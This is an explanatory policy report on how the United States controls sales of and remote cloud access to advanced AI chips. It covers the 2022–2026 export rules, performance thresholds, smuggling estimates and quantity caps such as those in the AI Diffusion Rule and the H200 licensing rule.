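# Controlling remote access to computing power and controlling chip sales: precision, quantity limits and suspension

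## Buying chips and renting them: where a government can intervene

Compute is the computing power a developer needs to train and run an AI model. Advanced models use thousands of specialised chips wired together in data centres, and most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China since October 2022, because US officials expect models trained on them to help China build weapons and surveillance systems. For the next four years, a Chinese company could generally still lawfully rent time on the same chips over a network, as long as the chips stayed in a country where American rules allowed them.

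A government that wants to limit who uses such chips can therefore use two kinds of rule. A chip sale control restricts the sale or shipment of the physical chips, and a remote access control restricts who may use chips over a network without owning them. Two policy researchers, Lennart Heim and Janet Egan, argued in 2023 that governments can control rented computing power more precisely and flexibly than chips that have already been sold, because the provider still has the chips it rents out. How much this helps a government depends on what exactly the provider holds.

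### Who holds the chips, the connection and the records

The simplest way to get compute is to buy chips, usually already built into servers, and install them in one's own building. The buyer then runs the network and keeps whatever logs exist. The seller knows what it sold, to whom, and where it was shipped, but learns little afterwards. If the buyer moves the servers to another city or lends them to an army laboratory, the seller's records won't show it.

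Many developers own chips but have no suitable building for them, so they use co-location facilities. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes these as businesses that lease physical space, power and cooling for other people's servers. The operator can count the racks and read the electricity meter, and it can lock the door or cut the power. It normally has no login to the machines, so it cannot tell whether they are training an AI model or forecasting the weather.

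Renting raw computing capacity is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider owns and keeps the chips and sells hours of use to customers, who log in remotely. All traffic to the chips passes through systems that the provider runs, and the provider can end a customer's use by closing the account.

| | Purchase | Co-location | Rental (IaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Developer | Developer | Provider |
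| Physical custody | Developer | Facility operator | Provider, or its landlord |
| Network connection | Developer | Developer, over lines into the facility | Provider |
| Records of use | Developer | Developer; operator meters power | Provider |
| Outsider able to end use | None | Facility operator | Provider |

How much a rental provider knows about its customer's work is less clear than the table suggests. A company that wrote to the US government about cloud computing in 2008 said that providers could not see the application a customer ran. Tan, by contrast, writes that providers have the technical means to monitor workloads but generally say they don't, partly to protect customers' privacy. Even a provider that never monitors workloads knows how many chips a customer occupied and for how long, because it bills for them.

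In practice, companies also combine these arrangements. A provider may keep its own chips in a co-location facility and sell capacity to a reseller, which sells it on to the developer, so the provider's invoice doesn't name the company training the model. Someone must also buy the chips before anyone can rent them. A government can regulate the purchase, the rental, or both, and for a long time US law covered only the purchase.

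### How US export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. For advanced chips, the regulations work mainly through licences. A seller must apply for a licence before making certain shipments, and BIS may grant it, with or without conditions, or refuse it. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends first on what the item is, then on three further facts.

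US export rules can require a licence because of an item's destination, end user or end use. Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, includes China, and a shipment there needs a licence that the same shipment to Britain may not need. The Entity List names organisations to which exports need a licence even when exports to the country generally do not. End-use rules require a licence when the seller knows that the item will serve a listed purpose, wherever it goes. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by ignoring the obvious conclusion.

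The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also announces in advance how it will judge licence applications. Under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the chip rules, officials presume they will deny licences for advanced chips bound for Macau or a D:5 country. For other destinations that need a licence, they presume approval unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Licences can also carry detailed conditions. One set, in the Federal Register (2026) for 15 January, caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what US customers receive. The recipient must also verify its customers' identities through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

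The regulations still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and handing it to someone else within the same country is an "in-country transfer". Either may need a new licence. Moving a legally exported chip to a user or country without authorisation is called diversion.

### Why renting was not an export

An export triggers these controls, and renting out a chip did not count as one. Hamamoto (2026), in *Does letting someone use a GPU over the network count*, a guide for companies that have to comply with export rules, lists the three branches of the definition: shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, and transferring control of certain spacecraft. A customer in Shenzhen who runs a job on a GPU in Virginia fits none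 of them, because the chip stays where it is and the customer receives neither its design nor any source code. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the definition dates from a time when equipment was normally shipped to customers and kept on their own premises.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded in a January advisory opinion that providing computational capacity falls outside the export regulations, because the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider was therefore "not required to inquire about the nationality of the customer". The opinion left some exceptions, though training an AI model was not among them. A provider that sent the customer controlled software or non-public manuals would be exporting those. A provider that knew its service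 would directly assist work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons would still need a licence, because that restriction applies to services as well as goods.

When BIS wrote the opinion, export rules already attached a condition about remote use to some hardware. A standing exception let exporters ship certain computers without an individual licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them "either physically or computationally". BIS decided that this condition did not bind a cloud service that drew on many systems at once, where nobody could tell which machine a given user had reached. That reasoning fits AI training less well than it fit the shared pools of 2009, because a developer training a large model usually reserves a fixed block of GPUs for weeks.

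Later opinions built on this one. In 2011 BIS told providers that they needed no export licence for foreign technical staff who could see controlled data on their networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) then found that letting customers use software in the cloud without downloading it was not an export either. Latham & Watkins credits that opinion with letting the online software industry grow without having to treat each customer's login as a possible export. When a commenter on the chip rules asked in 2023 whether rentals could undermine them, BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering a response (quoted in Hamamoto), but it did not withdraw the earlier opinions.

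Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote use under export controls, said that BIS had no power to require a licence when someone trained a model by remote access. Tan describes a narrower limit on BIS's power, which seems more accurate. BIS could not license the rental itself, but a licence to ship chips to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, could have included conditions on whom the data centre served. According to Tan, BIS had this power but historically did not use it. It had less legal control over chips rented out from data centres in the United States, because selling chips to a company operating there, even the subsidiary of a foreign parent, is not an export and so required no licence to which BIS could attach conditions.

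In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to use its power over chips abroad. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply large volumes of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The law firm Wiley judges in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule materially narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it.

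### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

Any rule about quantity needs a unit. US regulators use total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Counting chips does not work well because one new chip may do the work of several old ones.

The version of Nvidia's H100 built for large servers performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is nearly the same, at 1,979 × 8. The formula multiplies speed by bit length so that a chip doesn't get a higher TPP just because it runs faster on shorter numbers.

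Some vendors advertise "sparse" speeds, which assume that the hardware can skip part of the arithmetic, while others advertise "dense" speeds, which assume that it does all of it. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025), a chip maker's own guide, treats the dense figure as the hardware's true performance and warns that sparse methods tend to reduce accuracy. Nvidia's headline 16-bit speed for the H100 is a sparse figure, so putting it into the formula gives a TPP of about 31,700, twice the correct value.

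Exporters applying for a licence report the summed TPP of the integrated circuits in each item, according to the licensing instructions reproduced on CustomsMobile, a trade reference site. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. TPP measures only arithmetic speed, not how much memory a chip has, how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips, or how long anyone will run it.

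### Stock, rate and cumulative use

A stock limit caps how many chips, or how much total TPP, a buyer or country may acquire. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* is a small example. It let exporters send a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an individual licence. It was part of a January 2025 framework that BIS never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026. An allowance like this renews every January while chips from earlier years keep working, so a buyer who used it in full for four years would own about 6,800 H100s.

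A rate limit caps how much capacity a customer may use at one time. The November 2026 rule contains something close to one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is required once a data centre, or a linked group of them, supplies the companies in question with more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 760 H100s.

A cumulative-use limit is a cap or trigger set on the total number of operations a customer performs, at whatever speed. Applying one requires a way to measure use. A rental provider can roughly estimate the total from its billing records by multiplying the number of chips by hours, speed and an assumed utilisation rate, but a chip seller has no such measure.

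Renting chips can give a customer far less computation than buying them, because somebody other than the user can decide how long the rental lasts. At full speed, a thousand H100s perform 1,000 × 989 trillion, or 9.9 × 10¹⁷, operations per second. Chips in real use spend much of their time waiting for data, so we assume they achieve 40% of this, about 4 × 10¹⁷. A buyer who runs them for four years (1.26 × 10⁸ seconds) gets 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A customer who rents the same chips for three months before the provider cuts off access gets 3 × 10²⁴, one sixteenth as much.

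The advantage is easy to lose. If nobody cuts the customer off and the rental runs for five years, it yields 6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the four-year sale. Such contracts are common enough; Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asian data centres for five to seven years. A customer who expects a cut-off can also rent more chips at once. Sixteen thousand H100s do in three months what a thousand do in four years, so the power to suspend access does little to constrain a large customer without a rate limit. A trigger at 10²⁵ cumulative operations would catch a customer renting a thousand chips after about ten months. But if each provider counts only its own customers' use, a developer who spreads the work over five providers can reach nearly 5 × 10²⁵ operations before any of them notices.

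### Four questions to ask of any control

A government usually cares about who is computing and for what purpose as much as about the amount of computing, so the first test of a control is how precisely it targets users and uses. A licence requirement for a whole country applies to hospitals and weapons laboratories alike. A rental provider could in principle refuse one customer or one kind of job, but Tan notes that providers would then have to distinguish low-risk commercial work from high-risk training runs. One easier option in Tan's article is to apply remote-access restrictions only to chips that are already barred from export, which are more powerful than video streaming or data storage requires.

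A control can limit quantity by stock, by rate or by cumulative use, or it can set no limit. It also matters who does the counting. Tan cites reviews by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that found BIS already stretched by checking hardware exports, and expects cloud companies to do most of the vetting of remote users.

Suspension means ending or pausing access after it has been granted. A government that regrets a chip sale can refuse the next one, but the chips already delivered keep working, whereas a provider that rents out chips can close a customer's account the same day. Closing the account doesn't undo past computation, so a customer who has already trained a model and downloaded it keeps the model.

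Both kinds of control have gaps. Sale controls miss chips that smugglers divert after a lawful export, and under the old reading of the law they barely covered rentals. According to Tan, customers can evade remote access controls by splitting a training run across data centres so that no single operator sees its size, hiding their ownership behind shell companies, or disguising their location with virtual private networks. Neither control covers chips that China makes without American technology.

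## The US chip export rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) announced the first American rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule is a chip sale control in its simplest form. For chips, it took effect two weeks later and applied only to China. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists a presumption that officials would deny licences. BIS later explained that it gave so little notice because a delay of six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers.

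### The thresholds and the chips built to fit under them

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (Covington, 2022). Link speed matters because developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips, which must constantly swap results.

Nvidia's A100, then the most widely used AI chip, only just met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers two substitutes, the A800 and H800. These had the same TPP as the A100 and H100 respectively, but Nvidia had slowed their links to 400 gigabytes per second, so neither needed a licence.

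A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote, without naming products, that some chips outside the rule were nearly as capable at training AI models as the chips inside it. Its October 2023 revision dropped link speed from the test. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800, now needed a licence.

The revision also added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could avoid the TPP limit by using more, smaller chips. A chip a quarter the size of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 limit, and four of them would do the work of one H100. But its density would be about 19, the same as the H100's, and the revised rule covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covers chips with either a TPP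 of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. Its TPP is 32 below the threshold of 2,400, and its density is 0.3 below the threshold of 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
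|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No, until April 2025 |

The H20 is a weak chip for training. Richard Windsor, an analyst cited by Mobile World Live, put its computing speed at 14% of that of Nvidia's high-end chip. However, it kept the H100's fast links and has faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a trained model. A numerical threshold is easy for sellers to apply, but chip designers can also see from it exactly which properties to cut and which to leave alone.

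### Following the owner to other countries

Under the 2022 rule, a Chinese company could still buy chips through a subsidiary abroad. BIS cited credible reports that companies were doing so and using the chips to run data centres outside China. It responded by extending the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, though it would usually approve applications for these countries.

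From 17 November 2023 BIS also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was in Macau or a D:5 country. A seller now needed a licence to supply H100s to a Chinese cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt, but not to a German company's data centre in the same city. BIS gave Chinese cloud providers abroad as an example of what it was targeting. The requirement depended on who acquired the chips, however, so it did not apply when a Chinese company rented time in the German company's data centre.

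The status of this headquarters test became unclear in 2025. That January, BIS moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the new framework. It then declined to enforce the framework, and exporters asked whether the test had lapsed too. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, BIS confirmed that it was still enforcing the test.

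In 2023, before the test moved to a different regulation, it applied only when the seller knew that the chips were going to such a company. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* that the provision now containing the test imposes strict liability, so BIS can penalise a seller who did not know that the customer's ultimate parent was Chinese.

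### Why a sale control has to be broad

BIS told critics of the 2022 rule that it preferred focused controls to blanket ones. It added that China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian companies share technology with the armed forces, makes it hard to identify sales that will serve only civilian purposes. It therefore concentrated on distinguishing between chips. The 2023 revision exempts gaming and other non-data-centre chips with a TPP below 4,800. For more powerful gaming chips, and for data-centre chips in the lower tier, a seller can notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence. The rule does not distinguish among Chinese buyers of the most powerful chips.

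Exempting small orders would spare many harmless buyers, but it would also let somebody assemble a large cluster from orders that each look harmless. If a hospital buys one server containing eight H100s and runs it for four years at 40% of full speed, the server performs about 4 × 10²³ operations, far too few to train a leading model. If somebody connects 125 such servers in one building, their thousand H100s perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations over the same period.

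C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the chips are still at those institutions, or whether they are being used to model proteins or missile flight. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme or something similar.

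### Halting sales of the H20

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a regulatory filing that the requirement also covered other D:5 countries, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there, and any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speeds. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement brought back link speed as a criterion, which BIS had dropped from its test 18 months earlier. The order also covered AMD's MI308 chip (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*).

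The order quickly stopped further sales. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales before the requirement took effect, in the quarter that ended in April, and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The company sold no H20s to customers based in China in the next quarter, according to *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations* (Paoli, 2025).

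The order did not affect chips that Nvidia had already delivered. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban. It puts their combined computing power at about 220,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. One H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, so China imported roughly 1.5 million H20s.

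Within months, in July 2025, the US government signalled that it might allow H20 sales again, during a truce in its trade war with China, as Fortune (2025) reported. Sales did not recover, partly because China then restricted H20 imports. The US had been able to halt the trade alone but needed China's agreement to restart it. By late 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s under the licences it had received, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025).

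### What US law reaches after delivery

US law requires licences for some reexports and in-country transfers. A provision called General Prohibition Ten also bars anyone from using, storing, reselling or servicing an item, such as a chip, that they know was exported illegally. The ban on servicing is perhaps the most useful part for the government, since a large cluster regularly needs repairs and spare parts, and a manufacturer with a business in the United States has good reason not to help a customer it knows is using smuggled servers.

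These powers don't amount to suspension, because they depend on a violation and on someone US authorities can punish. Nvidia broke no rule when it shipped H20s before April 2025, so the chips' owners can lawfully keep running them. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI points out, and a Chinese company with no American business has little reason to obey General Prohibition Ten.

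The guidance of 31 May 2026 dealt with data centres that might already hold chips bought without a required licence. BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the chips if their activities otherwise complied with the regulations. Hogan Lovells infers that continuing these activities would not violate General Prohibition Ten.

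BIS could thus still tell such operators to stop. It has more influence over a data centre that wants to buy Nvidia's next chip, for example in Malaysia, than over one in Inner Mongolia. Even with that influence, BIS would have to rely on the operator to shut down its own machines, and would have to check whether it had.

### How many chips reached China illegally

The most recent full estimate, from Epoch AI's report, is that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total compute. At the upper end, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI compute.

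The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which gives about 700,000.

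Both calculations rely on limited evidence. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of it as reaching China. In the other, Bloomberg found that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia counted at its data centres, but this does not establish where the extra chips went. Epoch AI also had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered. It chose 25%, with a possible range of 10% to 80%, based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

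Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Those chips would have provided about 10% (possibly 1% to 40%) of the training compute China acquired that year. A ChinaTalk analyst later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, following Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% intervals in brackets.

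| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its black-market calculation. Customs records offer a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page describes this discrepancy as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would be roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents passing through Malaysia. Some of these chips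 may also appear in the indictments.

Tighter rules can increase smuggling. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of restricted chips entered China between April and July 2025, while Nvidia could not sell the H20 there. Black-market demand seemed to fall when the US lifted the ban. But smuggled chips cost up to twice the manufacturer's price, so the rules still limit what a Chinese developer can buy with a given budget.

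### What China makes for itself

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the export rules encourage China to make its own chips. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that Chinese suppliers might try to replace the restricted products, but it had aimed its controls at items that China could not yet make. In October 2022 it had also restricted sales of machines for making advanced chips, so the growth of China's chip industry also depends on those rules.

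According to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 older 910B chips by the end of March 2026. Cottier and Bye rate a 910C at 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs alone would equal about 690,000 H100s, close to Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

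Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI used one of Huawei's largest data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, to show what this output can support. They counted and measured the cooling units on its roofs from satellite images, estimated how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales over time to judge which chips filled each building.

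Huawei's Horinger data centre is estimated to have 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation in November 2026, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects on its *Huawei Horinger* page that the site will reach 141,000 by early 2028. Horinger is probably among the largest AI data centres in China, and the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate would fill eight data centres of its size.

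*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia across all its products. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows, but it also expects Nvidia to get more and more computation out of each gigabyte. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei postponed worldwide sales of its AI chips in September 2026 because it could not meet demand in China.

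While China's domestic supply is this short, American decisions about chip sales still greatly affect how much compute it has. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's computing speed and better memory. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the BIS rule could allow up to a million H200s to be exported. A million would have more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

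## Two attempts to cap the number of chips sold

The 2022 and 2023 rules restricted chips by performance but did not limit how many permitted chips anyone could buy. BIS has since written two rules that do cap quantity. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given most countries a fixed allocation of computing power, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. A January 2026 rule lets American companies apply to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, up to half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. Chinese companies have received far fewer chips than the rule allows, largely because the Chinese government has held up most imports.

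### Three groups of countries

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. According to Covington (2025), it required licences for advanced chips worldwide, so even a shipment to London needed a licence or an exemption. How easily a buyer could get one depended on the country.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the most favoured destinations were the United States and fewer than twenty allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could import any number of chips under an exemption. BIS would keep refusing licences for China, Russia and the other arms-embargoed countries. The remaining countries, about 120, formed a middle group that included India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

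Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. BIS would presume approval of applications until a country had used up its allocation, and refuse them after that. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its allocation to about 100,000 H100s, somewhat more than the estimated capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

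Exports counted against a country's allocation from January 2025 (PolicyRisk, *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*), although companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May. A buyer that rushed to import chips in those four months would therefore have used up part of its country's allocation.

Chips bought under the exemption for small orders, which allowed each recipient up to about 1,700 H100s a year, did not count toward the country's allocation. If thirty recipients in one country had each used the full exemption, they would have imported about 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the country's three-year allocation.

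### Limits for cloud companies and vetted data centres

A country could also obtain far more than 50,000 H100s through data centres that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had vetted, because chips for their operators did not count towards the country's allocation. The rule, officially titled the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, expanded an existing programme for "validated end users". BIS examines a data centre operator once, and sellers can then ship to that operator without applying for a licence for every order. In return, the operator meets security standards and reports to BIS.

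A company with headquarters in the United States or a favoured ally could apply for a single approval covering its data centres in most of the world. An approved company had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and favoured allies, and could place no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

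An American cloud provider with chips equal to one million H100s, for example, would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 outside the favoured group, including up to 70,000 in India. Three providers of this size could together have placed 210,000 in India, more than four times India's own allocation. Because the limits were percentages, a provider that doubled its total capacity could also have doubled its capacity in India.

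Companies based in the middle group could also apply for approval, but only for one country at a time. Each approval had its own limit, which rose in steps to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. The small general allocation therefore mainly limited buyers whom BIS had not vetted.

### Why BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS formally removed the rule 18 months later, as part of the November 2026 rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a few parts, including an exemption for chip manufacturing and its worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. No country ever ran out of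 its allocation, so arguments for and against the rule rely on prediction.

Its supporters could point to smuggling, which a country limit restricts without anyone having to identify the smugglers. Malaysia's trade figures suggest that 180,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the country in 2024 and 2025. Smugglers buying through ordinary dealers there would have exhausted an allocation of 50,000 long before reaching that total. However, they could have split their orders among front companies. Fifty-three such companies, each importing 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exemption, could have brought in 180,000 in two years without using any of the allocation, so BIS would still have had to find them.

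Critics objected that the rule insulted friendly governments. Poland and Switzerland faced quotas that Germany did not, though they had done nothing to warrant them, and the Trump administration said the rule would relegate dozens of countries to second-tier status. The allocation also ignored countries' size, so India had the same 790 million TPP as Malta. Vetted data centres and security agreements would have eased both problems, but only for governments and companies willing to accept American conditions.

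Nvidia and other American companies predicted that customers who reached the limits would turn to Chinese suppliers. Later events have weakened this objection, at least for the years the rule covered. Huawei cannot meet even Chinese demand, so a buyer in Warsaw or Delhi who had used up the allocation of American chips would have found few Chinese ones to buy. The objection may be stronger in the 2030s if Chinese production grows and countries have by then built their data centres around a supplier that never limited their purchases.

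### Reopening sales of the H200

The H200 rule came a year later and loosened controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed it would deny licences to sell the chip to China, but in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to approved customers there. On 15 January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application and may still refuse it.

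A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and it exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily, at about 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 does not qualify, at about 36,000 and 8,000. The H200's TPP is almost seven times that of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could legally offer China.

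The applicant must also certify that the exports will not delay any order from an American customer or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for one. Without these certifications, the presumption of denial still applies.

Only exports from the United States qualify, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must ship the chips to the United States first. An independent laboratory there tests a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. The detour also lets the United States collect a 25% tariff on the chips as they enter the country, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology.

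The rule is oddly stricter on Chinese companies abroad than at home. If Alibaba wants H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou, BIS reviews the application on its merits, but if the data centre is in Malaysia, BIS still presumes it will refuse, even though American officials could inspect the chips more easily there.

### A cap that rises with American sales

An exporter must show that the total TPP of a chip exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same chip shipped for use in the United States. The American total runs from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application, so it cannot fall over time.

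Suppose Nvidia had shipped 1.6 million H200s to American customers by March 2026. Their combined TPP would be 1.6 million × 15,800, or 25.3 billion. The limit for China would be half of that, about 12.6 billion, or 800,000 H200s. If American customers bought another 400,000 by December, Nvidia could apply to sell China 200,000 more. BIS could refuse the licence, but it could also grant it without changing the rule. The table continues this invented example to 2028, when American customers have retired most of their H200s.

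| | March 2026 | December 2026 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s shipped to US customers since launch | 1.6 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| H200s still running in the United States | 1.6 million | 1.8 million | 0.8 million |
| Maximum total exports to China | 0.8 million | 1 million | 1 million |

By the last column, China could have more H200s running than the United States. This is plausible because Tang and Tran reported in February 2026 that American data centres were already taking H200s out of service. The United States would still be far ahead overall, because its companies were replacing their H200s with better chips that China cannot buy. But the cap compares past sales of one product, which is a poor measure of how much compute either country has.

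If the real cap allows up to a million H200s, as estimated, then American customers had received about two million by the start of 2026. Tang and Tran estimate that a million is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year. AMD's MI325X has a separate cap based on its own American sales, so the total allowed for China is higher.

### What the buyer must promise

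The H200 rule controls chip sales, but BIS also included conditions on remote access. Military and weapons users must not receive the chips or use them over a network. A Chinese buyer has to describe how it will screen its customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are in China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran, or whose parent companies are based there.

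The conditions also cover models trained on the chips. A buyer that rents out computing capacity may not transfer such a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to anyone it has not disclosed unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out cloud capacity and has published the weights of many of its models. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s without BIS's permission.

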